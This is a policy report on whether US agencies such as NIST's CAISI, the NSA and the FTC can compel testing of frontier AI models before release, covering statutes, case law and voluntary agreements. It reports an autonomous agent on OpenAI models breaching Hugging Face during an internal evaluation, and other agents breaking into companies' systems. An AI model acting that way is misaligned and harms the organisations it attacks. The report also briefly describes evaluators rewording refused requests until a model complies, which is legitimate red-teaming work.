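# Whether any US federal agency can compel testing of frontier AI models before release

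## What compelled testing before release means

Pre-deployment testing is an evaluation, before an AI model's release, of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In the United States, the federal government does this by agreement. Companies can choose to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Whether any federal agency could require testing if a company refused depends on statutes, many of which Congress wrote long before such models existed.

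Some members of Congress want a new statute. On 17 November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory government reviews before deployment, a week after he introduced a bill to require them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Lau, Frame and colleagues noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill on frontier AI, was still rewriting it at the start of December. In this debate, "mandatory testing" refers to several different powers, and an agency can hold one without the others.

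### Frontier models and the people who test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means usable for many tasks, unlike software sold for one regulated use such as diagnosis or flight control. US officials and lawmakers define the frontier differently. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump left it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a threshold of cyber capability through classified tests. Under a proposal by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a developer would have to train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

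The measure a rule uses to decide which models it covers can determine whether it applies before release. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. As described, the bill would not cover a new model until well after launch, because a model earns nothing before anyone outside the company uses it.

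Evaluators give a model dangerous tasks and measure how far it gets. In cyber testing, the task may be a full break-in. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. In chemical and biological testing, evaluators check whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon. They also try to get around the model's safeguards, for example by rewording a request it should refuse until it complies.

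Some of this work needs a version of the model that the public will never get. A model that refuses to write attack code reveals little about how well it could write it, and a later user may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets evaluators see the model's unmitigated capabilities, as Nextgov explained in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Only the developer can supply a version with weaker safeguards, so an agency that wants this kind of test needs the company to provide one, and a legal right to read the company's files won't be enough.

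### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress creates federal agencies by statute, and they have only the powers that statutes give them, not a general authority to protect the public. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022) to a mandate that President Biden had announced in September 2021. It required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that their staff had a COVID-19 vaccine or took a weekly test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, issued the rule that November, with fines of up to $136,532 for a willful violation. The Court blocked it in January 2022. The majority reasoned that Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate the hazards of work, and that in most workplaces COVID-19 is not one because people can catch it anywhere. The president's backing did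 not enlarge OSHA's authority. The laws that create agencies bind the president too, as the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, notes in *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*.

A president who ordered AI companies to test their models, without relying on an agency's statute, would still need legal authority for the order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". During the Korean War, a few hours before a nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to begin on 9 April 1952, President Truman issued an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Court ruled for them because it found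 neither source of authority for the order. Two statutes did allow seizures, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and complained that the Act's procedure was too slow. Justice Black, writing for the majority, also rejected the argument that Truman could rely on his role as commander in chief or his general executive power.

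Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in that case than on Black's, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Jackson thought a president strongest when acting with Congress's authorization and weakest when acting against its will. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he saw a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends on circumstances. An order requiring AI companies to submit their models for testing, with no statute behind it, would fall in that zone at best. A company would try to show that the order goes against Congress's will by pointing to testing bills that Congress has considered and not passed. The steel companies had a stronger argument, because Congress in 1947 had voted down a seizure amendment while enacting a whole procedure for labor disputes. A bill sitting in committee shows much less about what Congress wants. But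 the government would still need to base the order on one of the president's own constitutional powers, and *Youngstown* makes the two obvious candidates hard to use against a private business in the United States.

Presidents can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, and most domestic executive orders work this way. For example, in 2023 Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to order the Commerce Department to collect AI companies' safety test results. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and his Executive Order 14409 provides only for a voluntary framework.

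### Four conditions

In this report, testing counts as compelled when it meets four conditions. Each can fail while the others hold. We can see this by changing one fact at a time in a two-week trial of whether a model can break into a simulated company network.

1. **The duty binds any developer.** A rule can exempt small companies and still meet this condition, but it fails if a company can escape by not dealing with the government. Suppose a Pentagon contract obliges the supplier to undergo the trial before release and pay damages if it refuses. A company that never bids for the contract owes nothing.
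2. **The duty applies before release.** Suppose an agency can order the trial for any model and fine those who refuse, but only after customers have complained. The results come when the model is already in use.
3. **The testing produces new results.** Suppose an agency can demand, before release and under penalty, every test report in any developer's files. A company that never ran the network trial has no report to send.
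4. **Refusal carries a legal penalty.** A fine, a court order or a ban on sale would all do. Suppose instead that an agency instructs every developer to undergo the trial before release, and nothing follows if one ignores the instruction. That is a request, however firmly the agency words it.

These conditions do not depend on who runs the test. Gottheimer's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, while Anthropic's draft would have developers test their own models and outside evaluators review them; either could count as compelled testing. The agency also does not need the power to block a release. Congress could require a company to undergo a test but let it release the model regardless of the score.

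### What counts as release

Developers release models in stages, so a rule that applies "before release" needs to specify which stage it means. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to a select group of private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. A rule that applied only before public release would not have required a test before those organizations got the model. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes earlier, before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". From here on, "release" on its own means the first time a developer lets anyone outside the company, other than its testers, use the model.

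A company's internal use of a model is separate from its release and can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI would not yet have had to test that model under a rule requiring testing before release. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the disclosure, covers systems that companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing.

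### Five kinds of power

People use the term "mandatory testing" for powers that range from requests to bans. Testers do not learn more as the power gets stronger, and they often learn the most through a request.

An agency that asks for consent can get whatever the company agrees to provide, including the model with its safeguards off and staff to explain the results. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Ball and Frazier note that companies have reasons to agree, since a lab that skipped federal testing would face bad publicity if cyberattacks followed, and cooperating might help it avoid stricter rules. But the company decides whether to take part and can withdraw. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the government defines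 the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Compulsory process is a legally enforceable demand for documents, answers, testimony or things, and it binds companies that are unwilling to cooperate. An agency can use it to learn what tests a company ran, what they found and what its staff wrote about them, but cannot use it to get results that the company never produced. The hard legal question is whether an agency can use a demand for "reports" or "things" to require a new test or to obtain the model itself.

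Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until an agency has reviewed the evidence and approved the sale. This is the strongest position for an agency that wants testing done, because the company must supply test results before it can lawfully sell the product. But the requirement covers only the kinds of products that Congress listed in the statute, so an agency with full control over one kind of product may have no authority over a model that its developer sells for no particular use.

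As a customer, the government can require testing in its contracts. That testing can be as extensive as under a voluntary agreement, and the contract can also give the government a remedy if the company breaches it. But a company can avoid these requirements by not selling to the government.

Last, an agency may be able to stop a release through a license requirement, an emergency order or a court injunction. This power produces no test results, but it gives the agency time and bargaining power, since a company may offer a test to get its model released. The administration showed in June 2026 that it would hold a model back when it required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced cyber capabilities. Whether an agency may lawfully use a stop order to obtain a test depends on the purpose for which Congress granted that particular power.

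In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than a dozen legal authorities and concluded that the government could not build a complete system for tracking and licensing AI without new legislation. Such a system would be a much larger undertaking than testing one model. Ball and Frazier addressed a question closer to this report's, whether the president can make labs undergo vetting, and thought it unlikely. But they examined only the Defense Production Act in detail and dismissed two emergency statutes in a couple of sentences.

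### The refusing developer

We can compare these powers by applying them to one hypothetical company, called the refusing developer. It is a US company that will release a new general-purpose model in 30 days, with users at home and abroad. It has no government contracts and turns down every request for testing.

The company has no federal contracts, so agencies have no contract terms to enforce against it. Because the model is general-purpose, a regulator of medical devices or aircraft has no obvious authority over it. But export law may apply to the model's foreign users, which could give the government a way to require testing.

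The 30 days match the longest access period in Executive Order 14409, but that is little time for government action. OSHA took about two months to issue its vaccine rule in 2021, even using an emergency procedure that let it skip public comment. Courts can act faster, and their orders may help either side. In 1952 the steel companies won an injunction about three weeks after President Truman ordered their mills seized. An appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, and the Supreme Court issued its final ruling 55 days after Truman's order. If the dispute over testing took as long, the refusing developer's model would have been on sale for more than three weeks before the courts settled whether the government had the right to test it, unless a court or an agency had delayed the release.

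## Voluntary testing by NIST and CAISI

If a developer refused a request from CAISI, government lawyers would look first at the statutes that govern NIST, because CAISI is part of NIST and has no powers of its own. Those statutes allow NIST to test many things, but only with their owners' cooperation.

### What Congress empowered NIST to do

Section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code describes NIST as "a science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". Most of its functions are services, such as keeping the national standards of measurement, developing methods for testing materials and systems, advising industry on technical problems, and working with private organizations on voluntary standards. It may also certify measuring apparatus and evaluate promising inventions that inventors and small companies submit to it. The section mentions inspection once, in a clause about helping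 the states make their weights and measures laws and inspection methods uniform.

The functions listed in NIST's statute are about measuring, advising and cooperating, and an order to test an unwilling company's model is not much like any of them. A lawyer arguing that NIST has this power would start with the words that introduce the list, which authorize the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". Read alone, that language sounds broad enough to cover a testing order. The director may also add activities, but they must be similar to the listed ones. Congress also attached no penalty, so a company that ignores NIST owes nothing, whereas OSHA's vaccine rule carried fines.

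Congress enacted NIST's instructions on AI on 1 January 2021, in section 278h-1 of the same title of the U.S. Code. NIST may support best practices and voluntary standards for AI systems' safety and resistance to adversarial attacks, and for auditing and benchmarks. Congress also told it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In August 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds (controlled environments for trying out systems), including ones that look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. NIST could run the two-week network trial in such a testbed, but Congress gave it no way to get the model from an owner who refuses.

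Both sections do allow NIST to sign contracts and cooperative research arrangements on terms it considers appropriate. This gives CAISI's agreements a sound legal basis, and NIST lacks only the power to make a company sign.

Section 272 also contains two restrictions that apply only to NIST's work on standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. NIST may not require anyone to design technology products in a particular manner, and no government agency may use information shared with NIST to regulate the company that shared it. These restrictions don't forbid compelled testing of AI models in general. They also don't protect developers that work with CAISI, so a company worried that its test results might reach a regulator would have to negotiate that protection into its agreement.

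### CAISI's place in the law

Neither section mentions CAISI. The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its testing agreements are better known under the name CAISI.

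As of July 2026, Congress had not written CAISI's duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee had by then unanimously approved a bill to do so. Transformer said the bill would let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and a little more money. Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a developer could still refuse to have its models tested.

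Without a statute, CAISI depends on the goodwill of whoever is in the White House. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics quoted in the AP story worry that political officials could alter or mute the center's findings, though others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

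CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies. So CAISI might not have enough staff to test every frontier model in the weeks before release, even if Congress gave it the power to compel testing.

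### How the agreements work

CAISI's predecessor announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. They provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service identified two weaknesses in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier companies.

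On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the instructions of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025 under which CAISI leads assessments of models for national security risks. Meta, which also develops its own large models, is not among the five labs with agreements, so Tom's Hardware's conclusion that every major US frontier lab now took part depends on whether Meta counts as major.

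An evaluation starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced. CAISI's staff run the tests, which may take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts, gives regular feedback. CAISI then shares information with the developer, which may improve the model in response. NIST calls these improvements voluntary, and Transformer reports that nobody at the companies or in the government has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

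It is hard for outsiders to tell what share of frontier models this testing covers. The more than 40 completed evaluations include tests of models already on the market, and NIST did not break the total down by company or release date. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the new agreements and did not explain why. Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found little, or it may have reported its findings privately.

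NIST's announcement of the agreements doesn't mention a notice period or a penalty for leaving. If an agreement promises access for a fixed term, the government might be able to sue a company that withdrew early for breach of contract, but that claim would rest on the company's promise, and neither of the NIST statutes would add a fine or delay the company's next release. CAISI would lose its early access and, more importantly, the version with weaker safeguards. It could still test the public version once the model was on sale, as any customer can. With the refusing developer, which never signed an agreement, CAISI would have only the public version from the start.

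### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump set up a second voluntary channel, led by the NSA, with NIST only consulted. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test for models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers who want to cooperate. The order cites the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute that would let an agency demand a model.

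Officials first use a classified benchmark to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The officials may share assessments with developers where appropriate. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, because the criteria are secret. The public also can't comment on the criteria, though it normally can on a federal standard.

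Mingyan Liu raised a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argued that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. She proposed bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

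The benchmark also measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, even though CAISI's own tests cover biology and chemistry.

Next, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. Every later step depends on this request. The NSA can't readily run its benchmark on a model it has no access to, so if a developer refused to ask, its model would probably reach the market without a determination. Even if the NSA did designate the model, perhaps based on what early users had published, the designation would impose no duties.

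A developer that takes part can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is for companies that run critical infrastructure to use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. The order doesn't require the government to finish its tests within the 30 days, or the developer to change the model if the results are bad.

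Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An NSA official therefore could not rely on the order to make an unwilling developer hand over its model.

The protection is narrow, because section 3(c) limits only what agencies may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use its export powers, and it did so against Anthropic later that month. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so the refusing developer couldn't sue an agency for ignoring section 3(c). It would have to argue that no statute allowed the agency's action, as it would have done without the order.

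Trump could also delete section 3(c) at any time, just as he rescinded Biden's order on AI. Doing so would not let the NSA compel testing, because developers' participation is voluntary under the rest of the section.

### From the rejected draft to the August framework

In early May 2026, before the order existed, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. By 21 May the White House had a draft order ready for Trump to sign. He rejected it hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

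The draft was already voluntary, according to a comparison by BGR, a lobbying firm. It gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and the signed version shortened the period to 30. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation, above NIST's director. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the two texts otherwise substantially the same. He called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but said the industry still feared that a voluntary system could later become mandatory.

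A developer that refused testing would have been free to ignore either version. The change matters for companies that cooperate, because it cut evaluators' time to look for problems by two-thirds.

The officials met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official said at the start of August that the framework was complete and talks on next steps had begun. The government does not appear to have published the text. In October, Liu was still calling for public criteria for choosing trusted partners and pointed out that the order has no public definition of a covered frontier model. Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. That reason is much weaker for withholding the rules on who gets early access or a list of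 participating companies.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

After AI agents broke into real companies' systems over the summer, the administration asked the industry for further promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use it in their communications.

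RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the four commitments. Each company agreed to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- have an internal team check that those controls work and fix any problems;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
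- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The auditor checks whether the company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring system ran correctly all year without testing whether its new model can break into a network. The wording leaves room for an ambitious auditor to go further, but the companies did not agree to finish an audit before each release, and each company's reports go to its own board.

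Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. By early November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

The auditors' independence is another weak point. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, argued that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. The accord does not change who selects the assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

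On 3 December the administration met six companies that had signed the AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before setting the minimum standards the auditor would check against.

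The accord and the CAISI agreements don't cover the same companies. Meta and Nvidia were at the December meeting but are not among CAISI's five partners. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but was not on the White House's list for the meeting. A company that stays out of both, like the refusing developer, isn't breaking a promise.

### Whether pressure can replace a mandate

Ropes & Gray argues that these voluntary arrangements can become mandatory in practice. When most of an industry joins a framework, it tends to become a standard of care, and companies that stay out face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. If a model helped an attacker shut down a hospital, the hospital could invoke that standard in a negligence suit, pointing out that the developer's competitors had let the government test their models before release. That possibility gives a cautious company a good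 reason to accept testing. However, the suit would come after the harm, and a developer that thought its model safe might well take the risk.

The strongest evidence that pressure works like a mandate is that five leading developers have agreed to testing that no law requires. Anthropic even renegotiated its agreement while it was in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But agreement doesn't show that a company felt it had no choice. Anthropic has proposed a law that would require testing, so it may have agreed because it thinks testing is a good idea. To learn whether pressure works like a mandate, we would need to see what happens to a major developer that openly objects to testing.

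Reputational pressure also works only if people can find out which developers refused testing. The NSA's benchmark is classified, CAISI no longer publishes its reports, and the Commerce Department took down its description of the newest agreements. A developer could skip government testing, and its customers might never find out unless the company or an official told them. The administration would need no new powers to publish a list of the models it had tested before release, and doing so would put companies under far more pressure to accept testing.

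Fear of regulation may be a stronger motive, but it depends on how likely regulation seems. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and Trump described the accord as "tremendous self-policing". Companies have better reason to fear the powers the government has already used. In June it made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that CAISI had only a peripheral part in those decisions. If a developer accepts testing to avoid similar treatment, the pressure comes from the agencies that can delay a release, and its strength depends on whether they can do so lawfully.

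The Congressional Research Service's three concerns about the June order remain even if the pressure is real. One is that major developers might decline to take part. Participation may mean answering probing questions about a model's design and training data, and the government's collection of these details could attract attackers. The refusing developer also has no government contracts to lose. Another concern is that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow. Outsiders can't check where the NSA set its threshold, but they know it is based only on cyber capabilities.

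The third concern is that the review might be too short. Reputation and fear may persuade a developer to agree to testing, but they don't give evaluators a right to more time. If evaluators discover on the 29th day that a model can take over a company's network, they can ask the developer to wait, but the framework allows the developer to release the model the next day anyway.

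## The Federal Trade Commission's power to investigate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and it can order almost any US company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. If a developer had tested its model and kept the results private, the FTC could probably get them. It would have much more trouble making the developer run a new test or give government staff the model to test themselves.

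The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gets its powers from the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), which Congress has amended many times. Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It exempts banks, airlines and some other businesses that have their own regulators, but not software companies. Other sections let the FTC demand information, go to court and write rules.

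### Special reports and civil investigative demands

Under section 6(b), the FTC may order companies to file reports, or written answers to specific questions, about their business, conduct, practices and management. It doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It decides what form the report takes and sets a reasonable deadline, and it can address a single company or a class of them. It usually picks fewer than ten, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get White House approval before putting the same questions to ten or more. That limit hardly matters here, because so few companies build frontier models.

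In October 2026 the FTC sent such orders to nine companies about their use of personal data to set prices and pay. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the companies had 45 days to answer and had to meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss the orders. The orders defined "document" to include employees' exchanges with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier developer that received an order with the same definition might have to hand over its engineers' conversations with an existing model about flaws in its next one.

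The fine for ignoring a 6(b) order is small and starts late. Congress set it at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to roughly $700 by 2025. It begins only when a company has stayed in default for 30 days after the FTC gives it notice. The refusing developer plans to release its model in 30 days, so it could ignore the order and owe nothing on release day. After that, a year of defiance would cost it about $255,000.

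The FTC's more serious threat is to ask a federal district court to order compliance. A person who still refuses to answer risks a fine and up to a year in prison, and someone who willfully makes a false statement in a required report risks up to three years. But the court needs time to hear the case, and the company will use that time to argue that the FTC's demand goes too far.

When the FTC suspects a violation, it uses a civil investigative demand under section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 57b-1). The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. The FTC must use these demands when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices under section 20. A company could therefore object if the FTC used a 6(b) order, supposedly for a study, to build a case against it without naming the suspected violation.

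The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to any person or organization that may have relevant material, even one that is not under investigation. This includes an outside evaluator that tested a model for the developer. The FTC can ask for documents, "tangible things", written reports, answers to questions and oral testimony, in any combination. Someone at the company that receives the demand must then swear that the response is complete.

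A company that objects has 20 days, or until the deadline for answering if that comes sooner, to petition the FTC to change or withdraw the demand. The time for complying with the disputed parts stops running while the FTC considers the petition. Section 20 sets no automatic fine for refusing to comply. The FTC has to petition a district court to enforce the demand, and the company faces punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's final order.

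Suppose the FTC serves a demand on the refusing developer on day 1, asking for its test records by day 25. The company petitions the FTC against the demand on day 20 and releases the model on day 30, perhaps before the FTC has ruled. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), courts enforce most agency demands that are relevant and not too vague, so the FTC would probably win in the end, but it would get the records after the model was already on the market.

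### Test results, the model and a test nobody has run

The FTC can clearly demand test results that a company hasn't published. Section 20 defines documentary material to include any record, report, memorandum, communication or chart, which covers a finished report on whether a model can break into a network. The FTC could also use section 6(b) to ask how the company tests its models, since testing is a business practice. The company can't refuse just because the results are trade secrets. Congress addressed that concern by forbidding the FTC to publish trade secrets and confidential commercial information, although the FTC may share them with law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential.

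A company has two stronger objections to a civil investigative demand than secrecy. If its lawyers commissioned the tests to prepare for litigation, it may claim legal privilege over part of the record. It can also argue that the demand is premature if nobody has used the model yet. The U.S. Code defines an FTC investigation under section 20 as an inquiry into whether someone "is or has been engaged" in a violation, which doesn't mention future conduct. For antitrust cases, the same section expressly covers preparations for a merger that might break the law once completed, so Congress evidently knew how to cover preparations but didn't do so for consumer protection.

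The FTC has a reasonable reply to the objection that no violation has occurred before a model's release. Congress let it demand anything "relevant to" unfair or deceptive practices, and another section lets it sue a company that is about to violate the law, which would be hard to do without investigating first. Most developers also sell earlier models and have made claims about safety, so there is usually some present conduct to investigate. A new company with no products or advertising would have the strongest timing objection. A 6(b) order avoids this problem because section 6(b) doesn't depend on a violation.

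Whether the FTC can demand the model itself is a harder question. A frontier model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, which the company stores as files. The FTC's procedural rules count electronically stored data as documentary material, so its lawyers could argue that weights are documents. They could also call a drive containing the weights a tangible thing. Congress added "tangible things" to section 20 in 1994, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code, and an agency that demands an object usually wants to examine it. The lawyers could therefore argue that if the FTC may demand a toy and test whether it catches fire, it may also demand a model and test whether it writes attack code.

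The developer would answer that section 20 provides for inspecting and copying documents. Federal court rules on gathering evidence in lawsuits expressly let a party "test or sample" what the other side produces, but section 20 has no such words. The developer would add that copying the weights out of its secure systems could expose them to theft, and that demanding its most valuable asset is out of proportion to a question about advertising. A judge who took these objections seriously might still order supervised access on the company's own computers. The FTC would have the best chance if it were investigating a particular claim that could be proved or disproved only by examining the model, such as a claim that it never gives instructions for making a weapon.

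The FTC would also need people who know how to test a frontier model. Under section 8 of the Act, the president can direct other departments to lend the FTC officials, who could include CAISI's evaluators, and to give it records they hold on a company. Developers that cooperate with CAISI therefore have reason to be cautious, because the president could direct the Commerce Department to give the FTC what CAISI learned about them. Even if a testing agreement promised to keep the results from regulators, the statute might override that promise.

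The FTC has a weak claim to the remaining item, a test that nobody has run, which is why access to the model matters so much. Its best argument comes from section 6(b), which lets it require reports in whatever form it prescribes. Companies must sometimes create new information to comply. In the 1970s the FTC ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report their finances separately for each line of business, which many of them didn't do in their own accounts. They complained about the cost of producing the figures, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the program in 1978. The FTC could argue that running a two-week network trial and reporting the score is likewise part of preparing a report.

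But the manufacturers were reorganizing information about past business, whereas a developer has no network trial score to report until someone runs the trial. Section 6(b) covers information about a company's "conduct" and "practices", so a developer that ran no trial answers fully by saying so. Civil investigative demands are even less suited to ordering a test. Under the U.S. Code, the sworn certificate covers information in the company's "possession, custody, control, or knowledge", which doesn't include the results of a test that hasn't been run. A court would probably let the FTC ask whether the developer had tested for network attacks and, if not, why, but would probably not let it use a question to order the test.

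### The inquiries into AI companies

The FTC has several times asked AI companies about testing. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page civil investigative demand to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had treated personal data unfairly or deceptively and whether its products had harmed people, for example by making false statements about them. It asked dozens of questions, including how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a new model.

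In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* that the orders sought information about investments and partnerships. They concerned competition, not model safety.

The orders of September 2025 dealt more directly with testing. The FTC sent them to seven companies that offer chatbots people may treat as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects, particularly on children and teenagers, before and after release. A company that had done no testing before release could comply by saying so. That answer could embarrass the company or contradict its advertising, but the 6(b) order would not require it to start testing.

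The FTC is investigating AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

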